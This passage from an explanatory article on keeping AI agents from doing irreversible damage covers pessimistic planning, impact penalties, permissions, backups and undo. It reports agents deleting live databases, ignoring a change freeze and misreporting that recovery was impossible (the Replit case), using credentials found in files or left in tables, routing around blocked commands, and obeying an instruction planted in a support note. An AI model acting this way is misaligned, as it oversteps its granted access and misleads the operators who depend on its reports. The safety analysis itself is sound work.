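where *u* is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action. They train a model on the data, subtract the penalty from every reward the model predicts, and then train the agent inside the model.

If *u* is never smaller than the model's true error, the agent will do at least as well in reality, on average, as the penalized model predicts. The proof, like the simulation lemma, expresses the error in a plan's predicted value as the sum of the errors at each step. If *λ* is high enough, the penalty at each step is at least as large as the model's greatest possible overestimate at that step.

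If rewards lie between 0 and 1, *λ* = *γ*/(1 − *γ*) is large enough, where *γ* is the discount factor. When *γ* is 0.99, *λ* is 99. If the model may have misplaced 2% of the probability for an action, that action's reward is then reduced by 1.98, nearly twice the highest reward for a single step. Long horizons therefore make the guaranteed version very cautious.

Nobody knows the model's true error, so developers must estimate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says they typically train several models on the same data and measure how much the predictions disagree. Suppose 49 of 50 models predict that the database is a copy and one predicts that it is live. The standard deviation of their predicted losses is 14% of the full loss, so with a *λ* of 1 the disagreement penalty is seven times the 2% that an impact measure would apply. But if someone has mislabeled the database in the training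 data, all 50 models may learn the same mistake and make identical predictions, which would reduce the penalty to zero.

The size of the penalty affects safety and performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained a walking robot in this way. When the penalty weight *λ* was 0.5 or less, the robot learned to exploit errors in the model and earned high rewards only in the model's simulations. With a *λ* of 1, it performed well in reality too. But caution can keep an agent from using good data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often falls short of expert performance even when the data include an expert's decisions.

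### Planning for the worst plausible case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that, like the system of Bengio and colleagues, weighs many theories of how the world works. At each step, the agent selects theories from most to least likely until their combined probability exceeds a threshold *β*. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case performance across these theories.

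Suppose the agent assigns a 98% probability to the database being a copy and 2% to its being live. If *β* is 95%, the first theory alone is enough to reach it, so the agent ignores the danger and deletes the database. If *β* is 99%, the agent keeps both theories and plans as if the database were live. An impact penalty would instead weight the loss by its 2% probability.

An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can choose actions for it. The agent asks the mentor to act when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan could turn out to be worthless. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks falls toward zero.

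Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event,

chance that the agent ever causes it first ≤ (1 − *β*)/*w*

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gave to a particular gloomy theory. This theory matches the real world exactly until the event happens, after which the agent never receives any reward again. No evidence can count against the gloomy theory in favor of the true one before the event, since both make the same predictions. While the agent keeps the gloomy theory, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The bound limits the chance that the theory ever drops off its list. The proof uses the same property of Bayes' rule as the guarantee by Bengio and colleagues.

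The designer doesn't have to foresee or define the event, which is an advantage over lists of forbidden actions. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is one in a million and the operator accepts a 1% chance of failure, *β* must be 99.999999%. Like Bengio and colleagues' system, the agent also needs the true theory to be among those it considers, and is impractical unless the theories are very simple.

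The result also covers only events that a program could recognize from the agent's record of what it has seen and done. If a live database looks exactly like a copy in that record, the result doesn't cover "deleting a live database". It does cover "deleting any database", but that event is no longer unprecedented once the mentor has deleted an old copy.

### When doing nothing causes harm

Critics usually object that all these methods make agents too passive. When Turner and colleagues raised *λ* far enough in SafeLife, the agent stopped moving. In their earlier grids, the agent never finished its task when *λ* was above 1, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the chance to pursue anything else. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that always planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

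Passivity is especially harmful when inaction allows damage. Suppose a full disk will crash a company's system and cost it $50,000 unless an agent frees some space. The agent can do so only by deleting a database that is 98% likely to be a copy. If the database is live, deleting it will cost $1 million. Deletion therefore has an expected cost of $20,000, which is less than the cost of the crash. But if the agent's reward doesn't account for the crash, a penalty measured against inaction gives it no reason to act. Attainable utility preservation can even penalize the agent for preventing the crash, because doing so changes what it will be able to do later.

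Inaction can also be a poor baseline for judging harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent stopped steering at any moment, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a suitable baseline is hard to define for every task.

One reply is to use asking a person, rather than doing nothing, as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Kosoy, which compares an agent with one that hands every decision to a human. Overman and Bayati tried four baselines in a separate coding test and got within 1.1 percentage points of the target harm rate with each, so the choice of baseline may matter less when the system adjusts *λ* from experience. In the full-disk example, asking works if someone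 answers before the crash and can find out whether the database is live. But an agent that is certain the database is a copy won't ask unless an externally enforced limit requires it.

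## Permissions, backups and undo

An agent that confidently mistakes a live database for a disposable copy may still do little harm if its login can't delete databases, or if its operator can restore the data. Neither protection depends on what the agent believes. Permissions lower *a* in the damage formula because the system blocks some mistaken actions, and backups lower *s* because the operator can recover much of what the agent destroyed.

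Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on both in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and decision rules before the main experiments. They make a database tool, but report no commercial ties to the makers of the databases or models they tested.

### Scripted mistakes

The first part of the study involved no AI. The researchers wrote 22 mistakes, such as deleting a table, changing every row or running a cleanup of test data on live data, and a script applied them to four databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. One live record in fifty was protected, and a mistake counted as causing permanent loss if any protected record was still missing or altered after an attempt at recovery.

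Without a backup, nearly every harmful mistake was permanent on all four databases. The researchers had predicted that at least 30% of the mistakes would turn out differently on different databases, but only 1 of 21 did. PostgreSQL and SQLite can cancel the deletion of a table if it is part of an unfinished transaction, while MySQL and MariaDB can't.

Restoring the basic backup that each database's makers recommend undid every loss of protected records. Without a backup, the mistakes caused 15 to 18 permanent losses on each database. The test favored recovery, because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake and nobody did any work in between. A company that restores last night's copy may lose a day's orders. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

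The researchers then tested least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its work needs. The restricted login could read, add, change and delete rows, but it couldn't delete or restructure whole tables. They compared this login with a filter that blocks commands matching a list of dangerous patterns. SQLite has no user accounts, so the table covers only the other three databases.

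| Kind of mistake | Harmful cases | Prevented by least privilege | Prevented by the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting tables and other objects | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the structure of tables | 9 | 100% | 67% |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 25% | 50% |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Cleaning up live data instead of test data | 3 | 0% | 0% |

These results mostly follow from what each method forbids. The researchers also wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week, so the filter's perfect score on changes to many rows is weak evidence that it would catch other people's mistakes.

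The case in the last row is the closest to an agent mistaking a live database for a copy. The mistake involved ordinary commands that the agent needs for its work, so neither method stopped it and only the backup helped. A login that worked only on test data would have prevented the mistake, but the study's restricted login covered both live and test data.

### Mistakes by AI agents

In the second part, agents worked on nine databases in 9,468 trials. The four main models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Most tasks contained a hidden danger. In one, the user said the disk was 95% full and told the agent to free some space immediately. Like AgentRelBench, the study compared the data before and after each run instead of relying on the agent's report. At least 20% of the trials with damage ended without a usable report of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns first.

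The table shows the share of trials with permanent loss for the main models. The first two columns of figures are for default permissions. No trial had a backup beyond what the database keeps by default.

| Database | Any protected records lost | Original records lost | Original records lost with least privilege |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
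| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 6.3% | Not applicable |

The first two columns differ because in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table and the original records survived. In 154 of those trials, the agent was literally following the user's instruction to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup. The researchers added the count of original records after seeing their first results, so it is exploratory.

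Cassandra is the clearest example of how *s* can depend on the database. Agents destroyed or altered protected records in 14.4% of Cassandra trials, about as often as on PostgreSQL. But Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before anyone deletes or empties a table, and restoring the snapshots undid all the losses in the 432 trials with default permissions. Snapshots don't cover changes to individual rows, and changes of that kind caused the one permanent loss under least privilege.

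The researchers added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing their first results, and they ran it within seconds of each mistake. The timing matters more for ClickHouse, which by default keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes, so an operator who noticed the deletion after ten minutes would have been too late to undo it.

Least privilege protected original records only where it blocked the command that caused the loss. On Valkey, nearly all losses of original records came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted login couldn't use. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, most came from deleting rows, which the restricted login still allowed. There, it mainly stopped agents from deleting the backup copy. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, a third to a little over half of the losses of original records came from agents obeying a malicious instruction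 that the researchers had planted in a support note, rather than from simple mistakes about the data.

With default permissions, the choice of model affected the rate of permanent loss about as much as the choice of database. The share of trials with permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models and from 0% to 15.5% across the databases. Attempts at damage varied about four times as much across databases as across models, as the researchers had predicted. However, their measure also counted deletions users had asked for and missed some kinds of update. When Kaya and colleagues corrected for most of the missed updates and looked only at the dangerous tasks, the result was inconclusive.

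Four of the seven preregistered hypotheses failed. Of the other three, two succeeded largely because of how the researchers had set up the permissions and backups, and the third concerned attempted damage. The setup also affected the results on individual databases. The researchers cleared MySQL's record of changes before each trial, which might have allowed data recovery on a real server. On Valkey, they put the live data where every connection starts, so agents that did not switch to the test data emptied the live data instead. They tested no frontier models or commercial agents.

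### Three deleted databases

In three well-known cases, more capable agents deleted companies' live databases. All three companies got their data back, but only one did so through a recovery function it controlled.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* describes how the agent got empty results from some database queries, then ran commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but nothing enforced it. The development and live versions of the app also shared one database, which the users hadn't realized.

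Nobody has established what the agent believed when it deleted the records. It later said that it had "panicked", but that is a poor guide to the cause. It had also ignored explicit instructions, so this may not have been an honest mistake. Its false belief about recovery is the easiest to document. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, a temporary loss could have become permanent. Replit then gave apps separate development and live databases.

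In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Alexey Grigorev, who was working with the agent, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He managed the systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and lists them in a "state file". That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of existing systems. Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

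The agent then loaded the old state file, which listed the live systems, and used Terraform to delete everything on the list. It had explained that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. Grigorev found this logical, still believing that only the duplicates would be deleted. The agent had permission to run the command without a separate approval. The command also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

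Grigorev had rejected the agent's advice to keep a new project separate from the live systems because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Since the accident, Grigorev has not let agents run Terraform commands on those systems. Grigorev also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and an automatic process restores one every night to check that it works.

The third company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the live database in nine seconds. The agent had been working in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume hosted by Railway, the company's cloud provider. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had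 guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", meaning the test environment.

The agent found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realizing that it could also delete volumes. Crane blamed Railway for offering no narrower permissions. Abdelwahab disagrees in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made it clear which one to choose.

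The volume's own backups disappeared with it, so PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy. People were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Railway later recovered all the data. It keeps disaster copies at another site, in addition to the backups that customers set up.

This case also shows that the same false belief can cause very different amounts of damage on the same system. Railway let users undo a volume deletion made through its website for 48 hours, but the agent used an API that deleted the volume immediately. If the API had offered the same 48 hours, the agent could have made the same mistake without causing a crisis. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

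### What a backup is worth

A backup can keep *s* low even when an agent has access to something very valuable, but only if the backup survives the error. Suppose losing a live database permanently costs $1 million, and restoring it from a backup costs $20,000 in downtime and lost orders. If *b* is the chance that the backup turns out to be missing or unusable, the average loss is

*s* = (1 − *b*) × $20,000 + *b* × $1,000,000

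| Chance that the backup fails | Average loss per deletion |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $20,000 |
| 2% | $39,600 |
| 10% | $118,000 |
| 50% | $510,000 |

If backups fail 2% of the time, those failures account for about half of the average loss. If the database becomes ten times as valuable while restoring it costs the same, the average loss rises from $39,600 to about $220,000. To keep the average loss at $39,600, the operator would have to cut the failure rate to about 0.2%. Backups therefore have to become more reliable as agents gain access to more valuable systems.

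The chance of failure also has to be measured for the specific error. A backup that survives 99.9% of hardware faults gives little protection against an agent that can delete it together with the data, as happened at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. Both companies had false beliefs about their backups, and an operator's false beliefs can raise *s* just as an agent's can raise *e*. A trial restoration or a close look at the permissions might have corrected the companies' beliefs.

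### More capable agents

Fixed limits should work equally well for a weak agent and a strong one, as long as neither can get around them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by whether their effects on the world can be undone, and gives each task a "reversibility ratio". The ratio depends on the agent's tools and is known before the agent starts, so a better model with the same tools would have the same ratio. But a more skilled agent may use tools its operator didn't have in mind.

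Even the small models in the database study sometimes worked around a blocked command. In the full-disk task, the restricted login stopped agents from emptying or deleting tables. In 6 of 36 pairs of trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the agent then deleted rows from the same table with a command it was still allowed to use. Blocking one command may therefore do little if another allowed command has much the same effect.

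Some agents also used an administrator's login that the researchers had left in one of the tables. In the 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents came across it 106 times and used it 24 times. In 18 of those 24 trials, the user had asked for a change to a table's structure that the agent's own login couldn't make. Two of the 24 ended in permanent loss. The task designed to test this behavior was uninformative because no agent found the login there. In 127 of its 288 trials, agents instead tried to guess another account, and the databases rejected every attempt.

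These results suggest that permissions hold when the system enforces them and the agent can't get hold of a login with broader permissions. The PocketOS agent also found its token in a file, and Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had searched for credentials. More skilled agents will probably be better at finding such gaps, so operators will need to leave fewer of them. The study tested only small models, so it can't show how quickly this will happen.

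Greater skill also didn't reduce the losses much in the study. Under default permissions, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters caused permanent loss in 12.7% of trials, compared with 12.0% for a model with 4 billion and 10.8% for one with 9 billion. The largest model was far better at ordinary tasks on some databases, completing 83% of them on MongoDB, while the two smaller models completed 4% to 17%. On OpenSearch, the two models that were better at ordinary tasks caused permanent loss in 27% of dangerous tasks, compared with 6% for the other two. These comparisons involve few models, but they fit the claim that a more competent agent can do more damage when its permissions stay the same.

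Tighter permissions also prevent some legitimate work. In the study's ordinary tasks, least privilege lowered success by at most nine percentage points where this could be measured, but it also blocked changes to table structure, even when users asked for them. Operators who want better agents to do such work have to grant the permission, at least temporarily, and accept that a mistake could then cause a larger loss.

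Undo may encourage agents to act when they should check. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete information. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. But if undo recovers 90% of the loss and leads an agent to make 2.5 times as many uncaught errors, expected damage still falls by 75%.

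That calculation assumes someone notices each error in time to undo it. A 48-hour window would not have helped with the false police tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. Agents also don't always help people notice errors. In another version of the same tests, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the missing information in at most half of the runs where they acted.

### Damage that no backup reverses

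*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent or its operator must be able to restore that state without outside help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A backup by itself meets only the first condition.

The researchers sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes, from those with nothing to undo to those whose effects are hardest to reverse. Of the 203 tools with something to undo, 115, or 57%, were in the hardest-to-reverse class. These labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. The figures also don't measure how often agents use each tool.

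Disclosure is the simplest example of harm that backups and undo can't reverse. If an agent emails customers' medical records to the wrong person, deleting the sent message doesn't make the recipient forget them. A backup doesn't help either, because the company still has its own copy of the records.

A payment can sometimes be reversed, but usually only if a bank or the recipient cooperates. In one test by Liu and colleagues, three models made a bank transfer without asking for confirmation. Restoring the company's accounts database to its state before the transfer would remove the record of the payment without returning the money, which could make the mistake harder to find.

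Restoring data can also do damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later work along with the agent's mistake. Merging the versions kept both the restored text and the colleague's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to settle overlapping edits. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work a full restoration is likely to erase.

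For these kinds of damage, limits have to take effect before the action. A $500 spending limit caps the loss from a mistaken payment whatever the agent believes about the recipient, but it must apply to total spending as well as each payment, because the agent could repeat the error. To prevent disclosure, Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that asks for approval when an agent has read any data and then tries to send something to a destination that isn't on an approved list. It also asks before other actions that are hard to undo. On recordings of 1,209 ordinary sessions, its rules would have produced about 1.6 requests per session. One user could manage that, but a company running 10,000 sessions a day would have to answer about 16,000 requests.

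Physical harm is the hardest to undo. Cruise could recall its software, but that didn't undo the pedestrian's injuries, and fixing MCAS couldn't bring back the people who died.
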